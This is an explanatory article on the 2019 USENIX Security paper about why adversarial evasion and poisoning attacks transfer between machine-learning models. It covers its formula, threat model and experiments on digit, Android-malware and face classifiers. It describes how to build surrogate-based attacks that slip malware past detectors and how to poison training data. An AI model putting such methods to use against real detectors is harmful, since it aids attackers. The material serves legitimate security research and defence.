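# "Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?" (Demontis et al., USENIX Security 2019)

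## What question did the paper take up, and where did it come from?

Adversarial machine learning studies how people can deliberately make machine-learning models fail, and how to build models that withstand such attempts. An attack computed against one model often works against another, even when the two differ in design and training data. Researchers call this transferability. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) set out to explain it with a formula and three measures, for attacks on both a model's inputs and its training data.

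Suppose an attacker wants to get a malicious Android app past a malware detector, the target model. The attacker cannot look inside the detector, so they collect malicious and harmless apps and use them to train a stand-in, the surrogate model. They alter the malicious app until the surrogate classifies it as harmless, then submit it to the detector. If the detector lets the app through, the attack has transferred. An attack that uses a surrogate in this way is called a black-box attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the detector and can compute the changes on it directly.

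To choose the changes, the attacker needs to know how a model classifies an app. A detector of this kind turns an app into a list of features, such as the permissions it requests and the suspicious web addresses in its code, and computes a score from them. A positive score means malware. For evasion, Demontis and colleagues use the loss −y·f(x), where f(x) is the score of app x and y is +1 for malware and −1 for a harmless app. This loss grows as the model gets the app more wrong. The input gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss rises as the features change. The attacker follows it as far as the perturbation budget, ε, allows.

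In an invented example, the surrogate scores the app at +1.0, and the attacker may add two features. Two permissions common in harmless apps have weights of −0.6 and −0.5 in the surrogate, so adding both lowers the score to −0.1 and the surrogate classifies the app as harmless. The target has its own weights and starts with a score of +0.8. If its weights for the same permissions are −0.7 and −0.4, the score falls to −0.3 and the attack also works on the target. If they are −0.3 and +0.1, the score falls only to +0.6 and the attack fails.

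Most models are harder to predict than a sum of weights. How much harder depends partly on a model's complexity, meaning its capacity to fit its training data. Developers reduce complexity through regularization, a penalty or limit applied during training. In a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to separate two classes by the widest gap, a setting called C controls regularization. A small C means strong regularization and a simpler model. Demontis and colleagues compare complexity only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, because the settings that control it are specific to that algorithm.

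Altering the app is an evasion attack, because it changes only the input to a detector that has already been trained. A poisoning attack comes earlier and tampers with the training data. Companies retrain detectors on malware they collect from the web, so an attacker can plant crafted samples for them to find. Poisoning that aims to cause mistakes on a few chosen inputs is called an integrity attack. Demontis and colleagues study the availability attack, which raises a model's error on ordinary inputs until legitimate users can no longer rely on it. They consider availability attacks much harder to transfer than integrity attacks, because an availability attack has to worsen the model's predictions on inputs in general.

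### The threat model

The paper divides an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. The paper's black-box attacker knows only the features, but can train a surrogate model on similar data, ideally drawn from the same distribution as the target's training data. This attacker cannot query the target for labels.

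Biggio and Roli (2017) used "black-box" differently in *Wild Patterns*, the group's survey of the field. They called an attacker with surrogate data and a surrogate learner "gray-box", and kept "black-box" for attackers who start with almost no knowledge and learn by querying the target. The 2019 definition restricts the attacker more in one respect, because it rules out queries.

It assumes the attacker knows more about the features. This assumption hardly matters for images, because everyone knows that the inputs are pixels, but it does matter for malware. Biggio and Roli give the example of an attacker who pads a file with code that never runs. The padding has no effect on a detector that monitors programs as they run, so the attacker must at least know which kind of feature the detector uses.

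### Transfer before 2019

Biggio, Corona and colleagues were the first to attack through surrogates in this way, in their 2013 conference paper *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They attacked malicious-PDF detectors that counted about 100 keywords in a file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal tends to corrupt the file. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear SVM could get almost every malicious file past it by adding 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker who trained a surrogate on only 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, succeeded nearly as often.

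These were easy conditions for transfer, because the attacker knew the type of classifier and labeled the surrogate's training data with the target's predictions. True labels gave similar results, however. Biggio and colleagues also used weak regularization (C = 100) to make their SVM surrogates match those labels as closely as possible, whereas the 2019 paper recommends strongly regularized surrogates for evasion.

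A few months later, while studying what deep networks learn, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that barely visible changes could make a network misclassify an image (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). Many of these "adversarial examples" transferred, meaning they also caused errors in networks with different layers and in networks trained on a separate half of the data.

Their figures for handwritten digits hint that regularization affects transfer. Adversarial examples that they computed on a weakly regularized linear classifier caused an error of 2% in a small neural network. When they used the same kind of classifier with extremely strong regularization, the error was 48.1%. But the second set of examples was also more distorted, by 0.14 per pixel on average against 0.062, so the higher error could be due to a better surrogate or to the larger distortion. A large distortion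 was not enough by itself to cause a high error, since random noise at a level of 0.3 caused an error of only 5%.

Over the next five years, other groups found more cases of transfer and proposed partial explanations. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) confirmed that adversarial examples transfer. They, and later Tramèr and colleagues (2017), observed that different models may learn intersecting decision boundaries, the surfaces where a model's classification changes, and that attacks transfer better when the boundaries intersect. Tramèr's group also studied which adversarial directions models share. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the group produced a case in which attacks did not transfer, and so argued that transfer may not be an inherent property of neural networks. It was still unclear which factors determine whether an attack transfers.

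Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) extended the finding to different types of model. According to the same survey, their attacks transferred between logistic regression, SVMs, decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and neural networks. Demontis and colleagues credit Papernot's work with the observation but find no clear explanation in it. Liu and colleagues (2017) came closer to an explanation when they noticed that two models' input gradients tend to point the same way where attacks transfer between them.

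Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *On the Intriguing Connections of Regularization, Input Gradients and Transferability*, the preprint of the 2019 paper, judged these earlier measures reasonable but heuristic. Because nobody had derived the measures from a definition of transferability, they argued, Liu's and Tramèr's groups had missed the size of the target's gradient. They also objected that Suciu and colleagues (2018), who had studied targeted poisoning, neither compared different learning models nor gave a mathematical formulation. These criticisms are brief, and they come from researchers making room for their own contribution.

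Other results support the complaint, though. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), reported that attacks transfer less between networks of greater capacity. Because they enlarged the surrogate and the target together, their comparison doesn't show whether transfer fell because larger networks are worse surrogates or because they are harder to attack.

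Attackers could already make evasion attacks transfer by aiming for a confident misclassification instead of the smallest possible change, starting the search from several points, or averaging the gradients of several surrogate models. The transfer of poisoning availability attacks had hardly been studied, apart from one preliminary test in a paper that Biggio, Demontis and Roli helped write.

### The Cagliari group's earlier work

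Many of the 2019 paper's methods came from the University of Cagliari's own earlier research. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) worked out how to compute a harmful training point. They copied a point from one class, flipped its label, and moved it step by step in the direction that most increased the SVM's loss on a separate validation set. The SVM itself changes whenever the point moves, so they used the mathematical conditions that any optimal SVM solution satisfies to calculate how the solution responds to a small movement.

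In the runs they showed, adding a single crafted point to 100 training samples raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. One of their tasks, telling a handwritten 9 from an 8, is also the digit task in the 2019 paper. They assumed an attacker who knows the training data, but noted that a real attacker could use a surrogate set from the same distribution.

The 2013 evasion paper grew out of a disagreement. Šrndić and Laskov had built a PDF malware detector on a nonlinear SVM, and the most aggressive evasion they could devise succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files. They attributed this to the SVM's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli recall thinking that the attack suited linear classifiers and that a fair test needed one designed for nonlinear classifiers. The gradient made such an attack possible because it shows which features matter at any given point, even when the function is highly nonlinear.

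The 2019 paper took gradient-based evasion and the aim of maximum confidence from this work. High confidence matters because an app that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary may well still be detected by the target. The 2013 paper also added a term that pulled the attack towards known harmless files, because the search could otherwise drift into regions with no training data, where a surrogate is a poor guide. The 2019 attack has no such term. Against nonlinear classifiers, it runs a second search from a randomly chosen point of the opposite class.

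The book chapter *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) treated evasion and poisoning of SVMs under a single model of the adversary. In 2015 Xiao, Biggio and colleagues turned to feature selection, the step that determines which features a learning system keeps. By then the group was formulating poisoning as a two-level optimization problem. The inner level trains the model on the poisoned data, and the outer level optimizes the poison to do the most damage to the model's performance on clean data. The 2019 paper keeps this formulation and the practice of optimizing one poisoning point at a time.

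The scheme did not work well for deep networks, because the exact gradient is unstable and takes a lot of computation. In 2017 Muñoz-González, Biggio, Demontis and others proposed back-gradient poisoning, which obtains the gradient by running the learning procedure in reverse. Their paper contains the preliminary test of transfer, in which poisoning points carried over between logistic regression, a small neural network and Adaline, an early linear model. In 2018 Jagielski, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru of Northeastern University worked with Biggio on a study of poisoning in regression, the prediction of numbers instead of classes. The three Northeastern researchers also joined the transfer paper.

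The interest in regularization came from research on defenses. Xu and colleagues had proved that training a linear SVM against worst-case input changes within a fixed bound is equivalent to ordinary training with a suitable regularizer. Biggio and Roli explain that such methods smooth the decision function and shrink the input gradients. The Cagliari group built on that equivalence to defend linear classifiers in spam filtering and malware detection. Demontis, Melis, Biggio and others also did a case study on secure Android malware detection. As in that study, the 2019 paper lets the attacker add features to an app but not remove them, so that the malware still works.

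*Wild Patterns*, a survey published in a journal in 2018, brought this earlier work together. The 2019 paper closely follows its threat model, uses much of its notation, and likewise plots a model's error against attacks of increasing strength. The survey also mentions that attackers had used surrogates with smoother decision functions against models whose own gradients were of little use. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, recommends using a smoother surrogate. The advice therefore predated the 2019 paper, but the group still lacked a way to measure how much a smoother surrogate helps and a test of whether the same advice holds for poisoning.

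### Authors and publication

The paper has eight authors. Ambra Demontis, Marco Melis, Maura Pintor, Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli were at the University of Cagliari, and Biggio and Roli also belonged to Pluribus One, a company in the same city. Matthew Jagielski, Alina Oprea and Cristina Nita-Rotaru were at Northeastern University in Boston.

Demontis and colleagues posted the preprint in September 2018. It was narrower than the final paper, and its title mentioned regularization and input gradients, which the final title does not. The preprint covered the size and alignment of the gradients but not the variability of the loss. They tested evasion on digits and Android malware, and poisoning on digits alone, with SVMs as the only surrogates. Their threat model still allowed the attacker to label surrogate data with the target's predictions, although their digit experiments did not do this.

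For the final version, Demontis and colleagues added a new poisoning attack on logistic regression, experiments on face recognition, and the third measure. They presented the paper in August 2019 at the 28th USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer-security conference, in Santa Clara, California. The code is available in SecML, the group's open-source Python library for testing the security of machine-learning models.

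## What decides, in theory, whether an attack transfers?

Evasion changes an input and poisoning changes the training data, but Demontis and colleagues treat both as the same optimization problem. The attacker starts from a point x and looks for the permitted version of it that maximizes an objective. For evasion, the objective is the surrogate's loss on the altered input. For poisoning, it is the loss the surrogate would have on clean data after training on the altered point. One definition of transferability and one derivation can therefore cover both attacks.

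### Searching for the best attack

The attacker searches by projected gradient ascent, computing the gradient of the objective at the current point and moving the point in that direction. If the move breaks a limit, such as the perturbation budget or the range of valid pixel values, the algorithm moves the point back within the limits. The algorithm repeats these steps until the objective stops improving, typically after about a hundred iterations. Random forests have no gradient, so an attacker needs either a more complex method or a surrogate that has one.

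For evasion, Demontis and colleagues use the budget to make the surrogate as confidently wrong as possible, instead of looking for the smallest change that fools it, because an attack that barely fools the surrogate may not fool the target. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen et al., 2016) supports this choice with experiments on five large image classifiers. Changes averaging less than 2 per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, fooled the model they were computed on but transferred poorly. With changes of about 23, the other models misclassified between 61% and 95% of the images, depending on the pair of models.

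### How a poisoning point does its damage

A poisoning point x affects clean inputs only through the model that learns from it. Write w for the model's parameters, J for the objective that training minimizes, and L for the loss on a clean validation set. The attacker's problem then has two levels:

maximize L(w\*) over x, where w\* is the w that minimizes J on the training data plus x.

To follow a gradient, the attacker needs to know how L changes with x. This depends on how L changes with the parameters w\*, which is easy to compute, and on how w\* changes with x, which is harder to find because w\* is the result of training.

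The solution uses the fact that training ends at a minimum of J, where the gradient of J with respect to w is zero. If x moves a little and the model retrains, w\* shifts, but the gradient must be zero again at the new minimum. This condition determines the shift. For a single parameter,

dw\*/dx = −(∂²J/∂x∂w) / (∂²J/∂w²).

The numerator measures how much moving the training point changes the slope of the objective with respect to the parameter, and the denominator measures how quickly that slope changes as the parameter itself changes. For example, a hypothetical model might learn one number w from one training point x by minimizing J = ½(w − x)² + ½λw², where λ sets the strength of regularization. The numerator is then −1 and the denominator is 1 + λ. Moving x by 1 shifts w by 0.5 when λ = 1 but by only 0.1 when λ = 9, so the same poisoning point has much less influence when regularization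 is stronger.

With many parameters, the division becomes multiplication by an inverse matrix, and the full poisoning gradient is

∇ₓL − (∇ₓ∇wJ)(∇²wJ)⁻¹∇wL.

The first term covers any direct effect of x on the validation loss, as in a kernel SVM, which scores an input by comparing it with training points. The second term covers the effect of x through retraining. The same formula also works for integrity attacks if the attacker fills the validation set with the few inputs they want the model to get wrong.

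Demontis and colleagues also used this method to derive a new attack on logistic regression, a linear classifier that estimates the probability of a class. Their attack maximizes the validation loss directly, whereas an earlier one maximized a different objective. The new attack uses a matrix of second derivatives in which each training point has a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the point's correct label. The weight is largest for points the model is unsure about, so these points do the most to limit changes in the parameters.

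### From a definition to a formula

Demontis and colleagues define the transferability of an evasion attack as the target's loss at the attacked point:

T = ℓ(y, x + δ̂, w).

Here ℓ is the loss, w stands for the target's parameters, and δ̂ is the perturbation that the attacker computed on the surrogate. To see what T depends on, they replace the target's loss near x with a straight-line approximation. Writing g for the target's input gradient at x,

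T ≈ ℓ(y, x, w) + δ̂·g.

The first term is the loss before the attack, so the attack adds δ̂·g. The next step is to find δ̂. If the surrogate's loss is also treated as a straight line, with gradient ĝ, the best perturbation of Euclidean length ε points along ĝ:

δ̂ = ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖.

Putting this into δ̂·g gives ε(ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖. Multiplying and dividing by ‖g‖ separates the result into two of the paper's measures:

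loss increase ≈ ε × ‖g‖ × (ĝ·g)/(‖ĝ‖‖g‖) = ε × S × R ≤ ε × S.

S is the length of the target's gradient, and R is the cosine of the angle between the target's gradient and the surrogate's. A white-box attacker uses the target's own gradient, so R = 1 and the increase in the target's loss reaches its maximum, ε × S. R is therefore the fraction of the white-box increase that a transferred attack achieves. If R is negative, the attack lowers the target's loss.

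Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4), the surrogate's is (1, 0) and ε is 0.1. The target's gradient has length 5, so a white-box attack raises the loss by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients, R, is 3/5, or 0.6. The surrogate's perturbation is (0.1, 0), which raises the target's loss by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, or 0.6 of the white-box increase. A surrogate gradient of (100, 0) would give the same perturbation, because the size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out. For a given target and budget, the choice of surrogate affects the loss increase in this formula only through R.

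Simon-Gabriel et al. (2018) had already derived the white-box increase in loss for evasion in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Demontis et al. added the second model, which introduced R. They also extended the argument to poisoning by replacing the loss on one input with the validation loss, and the input gradient with the poisoning gradient.

#### Other ways of measuring the budget

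The cosine is the exact ratio only when the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm). Attacks on images often limit the largest change to any one pixel instead (ℓ∞), and the paper's malware attacks limit the total change across features (ℓ1). Under ℓ∞, the attacker changes every feature by the full ε in the direction given by the gradient's sign, and S is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Under ℓ1, the attacker uses the budget on the features with the largest gradients, and S is the largest absolute value in the gradient.

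The table shows the difference for a target gradient of (3, 4), a surrogate gradient of (4, 3) and ε = 0.1. The cosine between the two gradients is 0.96 throughout.

| Norm | Surrogate's perturbation | Transferred increase | White-box increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0.1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| ℓ2 | (0.08, 0.06) | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

Under ℓ∞ the transferred attack is as effective as one computed on the target itself, because the two gradients have the same signs. The cosine can also overstate how well an attack transfers. A surrogate gradient of (4, −0.1) has a cosine of 0.58 with the target's, but the ℓ∞ attack moves the second feature the wrong way and lowers the target's loss by 0.1. Demontis and colleagues note that the definition of alignment changes slightly for other norms.

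### Why the variability of the loss might matter

The paper's remaining measure, V, comes from a separate argument about where the search for an attack ends. A complex surrogate can have an irregular loss, with many small peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at one of them. If that peak exists only because of the surrogate's particular training data, the target probably has no peak in the same place. The attack could then fail even against a model of the same type trained on different data. A simpler surrogate has a smoother loss, so the search is more likely to reach a region where other models are wrong too.

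The linear approximation cannot capture local peaks, because a straight line has none. Liu and colleagues found an example of such a feature in a real network, VGG-16. Around one photograph, the region that VGG-16 classified correctly had a small hole. An attack that lands in the hole fools VGG-16, but the other four networks had no hole there.

To measure this instability, Demontis and colleagues retrain the surrogate on different samples from the same distribution and record its loss at the starting point each time. V is the variance of those losses. If three retrained surrogates had losses of 1, 2 and 3, V would be about 0.67.

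V is an indirect measure because it captures how much the height of the loss varies, not whether its peaks move. If the losses of the three surrogates differed only by a constant, V would be above zero, but their gradients and the attacks computed on them would be identical. The case for V therefore depends more on experiments than the case for S and R does.

### Where model complexity comes in

The link between complexity and S is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Its score is a weighted sum of the features, so its input gradient is its weights, up to sign. Regularization keeps the weights, and therefore S, small. In a neural network that Demontis and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, stronger regularization likewise reduced the average gradient size and the error under attack.

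The poisoning gradient of an SVM is proportional to the weight that training gives the poisoning point, which tends to be larger when regularization is weak. A complex (weakly regularized) target should therefore be more vulnerable to poisoning as well as evasion. A complex surrogate fits its training data closely, so it changes more when the data change, which raises V, the variability of its loss landscape.

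The formula doesn't determine how complexity relates to R. Demontis and colleagues argue that smoother surrogates have more stable gradients, and that in evasion attacks these gradients align better, on average, with those of other models. For poisoning, a surrogate may need to match the target's level of regularization, because changing that level can move the best poisoning points to quite different regions.

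Like complexity, S and V can be compared only between models trained with the same algorithm. One reason is that different algorithms can put scores on different scales. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 10 would leave its classifications unchanged but make S 10 times as large and V 100 times as large. Within one algorithm, the training objective gives the scores a common scale. SVM training, for example, favors scores of at least +1 for one class and at most −1 for the other, whatever the regularization. R is a cosine, so rescaling doesn't affect it, and an attacker can use it to compare surrogates of different types.

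### How far the linear approximation holds

The first-order approximation is exact only for infinitely small changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that curvature may dominate for larger ones, although in their experiments the approximation's predictions closely matched the measured damage.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that how well a linear approximation of the loss holds depends on the network. They attacked classifiers of small color photographs, changing each pixel by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. An attack that used a single gradient reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 38.0%, and one that recomputed the gradient 20 times reduced it to 0.2%. They then trained the network further on attacked images, which made its loss much less curved. After that, the two attacks reduced accuracy to 61.0%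 and 56.9%, so using one gradient was almost as effective as using 20. This agrees with Demontis and colleagues' remark that the approximation may hold for larger changes if a model has low curvature, for example from strong regularization. Their formula relies on this approximation, so it should be least reliable for complex networks.

S can be misleading when the loss is sharply curved. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined an image classifier trained to resist one-step attacks. Its gradients were larger on average than those of an ordinary version (0.17 against 0.10), yet a one-step white-box attack caused an error rate of only 26.6%, against 69.6% for the ordinary version. The loss curved so sharply close to each image that the gradient poorly predicted the effect of a full attack step. A one-step attack computed on another network caused more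 errors in the trained classifier than the white-box attack did, at 36.3%.

In some of their poisoning experiments, Demontis and colleagues found that transferred attacks beat white-box ones, which the formula rules out because R is never above 1. They explain that a smoother surrogate can lead the search to a better attack than the target's own gradient does. The formula's approximation is also harder to justify for poisoning, since poisoning points usually have no perturbation budget and can end up far from where they started.

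#### Gradients change along the way

S and R describe the gradients at the original input, but the paper's attacks take many steps and compute a new gradient at each one. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tracked the cosine between the gradients of ten pairs of networks during such an attack. After some initial steps, the gradients increasingly pointed in different directions. Li and colleagues suggest a vicious circle in which the attack fools the surrogate more than the target, so the two models' predictions diverge, and with the loss they used, this pushes the gradients further apart. The loss −y·f(x) avoids that effect because it always rises at the same rate as the score falls, but the gradient of the score can still change from point to point.

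A low R at the starting point doesn't rule out transfer either. Liu and colleagues reported that the gradients of their large image classifiers were almost at right angles to each other, with cosines close to 0, yet one-step attacks made the other models misclassify 75% to 93% of the images. Demontis and colleagues cite this work for observing that gradients align between models where attacks transfer, but it was the decision boundaries that lined up well.

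These results may be compatible with the formula. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and less for larger images. A cosine near zero can therefore be well above chance, and a large budget can make up for a small R. But the shared boundaries may also reflect similarities between the models that aren't visible in their gradients at the original image.

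#### A higher loss is not always a mistake

The formula predicts how much the loss increases, but an attacker usually cares about whether the target gets the input wrong. With the loss −y·f(x), the target is wrong when the loss is above zero. In the ℓ2 example, the white-box attack raised the loss by 0.5 and the transferred attack raised it by 0.3. If the loss starts at −0.4, only the white-box attack succeeds. If it starts at −0.2, both succeed, and if it starts at −1, neither does. R is 0.6 in all three cases. An attack's success rate therefore also depends on how confident the target was before the attack.

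Demontis and colleagues average each measure over many inputs. If S and R are high on different inputs, the product of their averages overstates the average increase. The derivation also leaves out limits on individual features. An attacker who can only add features to an app can't follow the gradient where that would mean removing one, so alignment on those features doesn't help.

#### What an attacker can measure

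Computing R requires the target's gradient, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge this and instead offer general guidelines for choosing a surrogate. The attacker can still estimate V, which requires only the surrogate and samples of data. A defender has the target and can compute R quickly for any surrogate without running an attack.

S has the same limitation as R. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) studied attacks on commercial image-recognition services, whose gradients were unavailable to the researchers. It therefore tested the role of gradient size on the researchers' own models, with one network as the target and others as surrogates. Attacked images with larger gradients on the target tended to transfer better, as Demontis and colleagues had concluded.

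## What did the experiments show?

Demontis and colleagues tested their explanation on three classification tasks: distinguishing handwritten 8s from 9s (MNIST89), malicious Android apps from harmless ones (DREBIN), and photographs of one famous person from photographs of five others (LFW, or Labeled Faces in the Wild). They used digits and apps in the evasion experiments, and digits and faces in the poisoning experiments.

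The three linear learning algorithms are the SVM, logistic regression and the ridge classifier, which fits its weights by least squares. The others are neural networks, an SVM with an RBF kernel (which compares inputs by their distance) and random forests (in which many decision trees vote). Demontis and colleagues trained a high-complexity and a low-complexity classifier with each algorithm, choosing settings that gave the digit classifiers similar accuracy.

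The labels "high complexity" and "low complexity" are relative. A ridge classifier with a penalty of 10 is low-complexity in the digit evasion experiments and high-complexity in the digit poisoning ones. For digit evasion, the two linear SVMs have C = 100 and C = 0.01, a ratio of 10,000, while the two logistic classifiers have C = 10 and C = 1. A bigger gap in results between the SVMs than between the logistic classifiers may therefore only reflect the bigger difference in their settings.

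Each result is an average over 10 repetitions with different random splits of the data. For digit evasion, each repetition used 5,900 images to train the targets, another 5,900 to train the surrogates, and 1,000 for testing. Demontis and colleagues then tested every surrogate's attacks on every target. A surrogate's transfer rate is the mean error of all the targets on its attacks. *Transferability of Evasion Attacks*, a tutorial for the group's SecML software library, computes it the same way. The rate includes mistakes the targets would have made without any attack. These mistakes matter little for digits but a lot for faces, where the models get 13% to 26% of the images wrong even without an attack.

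### Which targets were vulnerable

Pixel values in MNIST89 run from 0 to 1, so turning a single pixel from black to white uses a budget of ε = 1. The same budget spread evenly over all 784 pixels changes each by about 0.036. At ε = 1, a white-box attack raised the error from 3% to 96% for the high-complexity linear SVM, but only from 2% to 19% for the low-complexity one.

The table gives the white-box error in percent, with the high-complexity version first in each pair. On DREBIN, ε is the number of features the attacker may add, and the error is the share of malware that gets past a detector set to flag 0.5% of harmless apps. In the poisoning experiments, poisoned samples make up 20% of the training set.

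| Learning algorithm | Evasion, MNIST89 (ε = 1) | Evasion, DREBIN (ε = 5) | Poisoning, MNIST89 | Poisoning, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96 / 19 | 98 / 27 | 34 / 9 | 44 / 30 |
| Logistic regression | 89 / 60 | 84 / 57 | 31 / 28 | 44 / 43 |
| Ridge | 100 / 83 | 99 / 34 | 32 / 32 | 44 / 39 |
| RBF SVM | 17 / 10 | 49 / 17 | 37 / 14 | 46 / 28 |
| Neural network | 31 / 21 | 57 / 35 | not tested | not tested |

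In every evasion pair, the more complex model was easier to attack. It also had the larger input gradients, as the formula predicts. In their conference talk, Demontis and colleagues gave average gradient sizes for the two RBF SVMs on digits: 0.16 for the more complex model and 0.08 for the simpler one.

The digit results also show why S can't be used to compare the vulnerability of different algorithms. The high-complexity logistic classifier had the largest gradients, yet the high-complexity ridge classifier was more vulnerable. Nonlinear models tended to resist attacks better than linear ones, although the strongly regularized linear SVM did about as well as the regularized neural network.

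### Which surrogates worked best for evasion

Low-complexity surrogates produced evasion attacks that transferred better, whichever algorithm the attacker used. The next table shows transfer rates in percent, again with the high-complexity version first.

| Surrogate | MNIST89, all surrogate data (ε = 2) | MNIST89, 20% of the data (ε = 2) | DREBIN, all surrogate data (ε = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 22 / 69 | 41 / 64 | 43 / 62 |
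| Logistic regression | 31 / 51 | 51 / 57 | 53 / 64 |
| Ridge | 21 / 43 | 18 / 39 | 25 / 44 |
| RBF SVM | 57 / 68 | 57 / 64 | 51 / 62 |
| Neural network | 56 / 66 | 55 / 58 | 58 / 62 |

The most striking results are for the linear SVMs. On digits at ε = 2, a white-box attack on the high-complexity SVM causes an error of 100%. An attacker who trains the same algorithm with the same settings on different data causes an error of only 27%, while one who uses the low-complexity SVM instead causes an error of 80%.

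Gradient alignment (R) fits this result. It averages 0.14 between two high-complexity SVMs trained on different data, 0.32 when the surrogate is a low-complexity SVM instead, and 0.88 when both are low-complexity. But a high R does not mean a high error. At ε = 1, attacks from the low-complexity surrogate caused an error of 28% in the high-complexity target and only 14% in the low-complexity target. The error was higher in the high-complexity target, despite its much poorer alignment with the surrogate, because it is much more vulnerable to attack.

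In the evasion experiments, surrogates whose loss varied more across 10 training sets (higher V) also transferred worse than simpler ones, as expected. But stronger regularization both lowered V and improved gradient alignment (R), so the experiments can't show how much V contributes by itself.

The choice of surrogate mattered most at medium budgets. At ε = 5, digit attacks crafted on the low-complexity linear SVM had a transfer rate of 96%, but even those crafted on the high-complexity one reached 73%.

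#### Attacks with less data

With most low-complexity surrogates, an attacker who had a fifth of the surrogate data (1,180 digits) did nearly as well as one who had all of it. The linear SVM's transfer rate fell from 69% to 64%, and the neural network's from 66% to 58%. Demontis and colleagues conclude that an attacker can fool most classifiers with a small amount of similar data, no queries and almost no knowledge of the model.

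With less training data, the transfer rate of the high-complexity linear SVM surrogate rose from 22% to 41%, and that of the high-complexity logistic surrogate rose from 31% to 51%. The paper does not explain this. One possible explanation is that using less data in effect regularizes these models more strongly, because C multiplies a loss summed over all training points, so with fewer points the penalty on large weights counts for more. However, the ridge surrogates did not improve, and nobody has tested this explanation on the paper's models.

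### Why random forests failed on digits but not on malware

Demontis and colleagues attacked random forests only with examples crafted on surrogate models. On digits at ε = 1, attacks from almost every surrogate raised the forests' error from 2% to around 50%, which is about the same as guessing between two classes. The same attacks usually caused error rates below 30% in the other models.

Demontis and colleagues examined the trees and found thresholds that a tiny change could cross. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The thresholds in trees of this kind come from values in the training data. If a pixel is almost always black in one class and white in the other, the threshold can be very close to black or white. An attack that limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation changes nearly every pixel a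 little, so it probably crosses a threshold on every path through a tree.

On DREBIN, the attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 features. Most trees in a forest don't use the few features that change, so the majority vote usually stays the same. At the limit of ε = 30, attacks built on the best surrogate raised the forests' error only from 5% to 15%. The forests' weakness on digits therefore came from the combination of the forest and the type of perturbation.

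### Poisoning

In the poisoning experiments on digits, Demontis and colleagues trained each model on 500 clean images and up to 125 poisoned ones, so at most 20% of the training set was poisoned. For faces, they used 300 clean images.

High-complexity targets were again easier to damage with small amounts of poison. With 5% poison, about 26 images, the error of the high-complexity linear SVM on digits rose from 4% to 30%, while that of the low-complexity one rose from 4% to 6%. For logistic regression and ridge, the simpler model's advantage shrank as the poison increased. Between 5% and 20% poison, the error of the high-complexity logistic classifier rose from 24% to 31%, while that of the low-complexity one rose from 9% to 28%. At 20% poison, both ridge classifiers had an error of 32%.

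Poisoning attacks crafted on surrogate models barely affected random forests on digits, raising their error from 5% to at most 6%. The error of neural networks rose from 4% to at most 12%, and attacks from low-complexity linear surrogates had almost no effect on them. Demontis and colleagues suggest that models with a large capacity can fit the odd-looking poisoned digits without changing how they classify the rest. This explanation seems to conflict with the finding that complex models are more vulnerable, but that finding only compares models trained with the same algorithm.

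On the face data, the models were no longer nearly immune to poisoning. When 20% of the training data was poison, the error of the random forests rose from 21% to 30% in one version and from 22% to 31% in the other. The error of the two fully connected neural networks roughly doubled, from 16% and 17% to as much as 34%, and that of a convolutional network rose from 26% to 37%.

#### Does it help to match the target's complexity?

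For poisoning, Demontis and colleagues concluded that the best surrogates are generally those with a similar level of regularization to the target. Their results support this when the surrogate and the target use the same algorithm. In 13 of the 16 such comparisons at 20% poison, across digits and faces, the surrogate with matching complexity did more damage. The effect is clear for RBF SVMs on digits. Against the high-complexity target, the matching surrogate caused an error of 42%, compared with 10% for the low-complexity surrogate. Against the low-complexity target, the matching surrogate caused an error of 13%, compared with 4% for the high-complexity one.

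When the surrogate and target use different algorithms, matching their complexity is a poor guide to how well an attack transfers. On digits, low-complexity logistic surrogates raised the error of the low-complexity linear SVM to 26%, compared with only 9% for both a surrogate SVM with the target's settings and the white-box attack. Low-complexity logistic and ridge surrogates also raised the high-complexity SVM's error to 40% and 41%, compared with 29% for the matching SVM, so low complexity in both models could explain only the first result. For all six linear targets on digits, the most damaging surrogate was either the low-complexity logistic model or the low-complexity ridge model.

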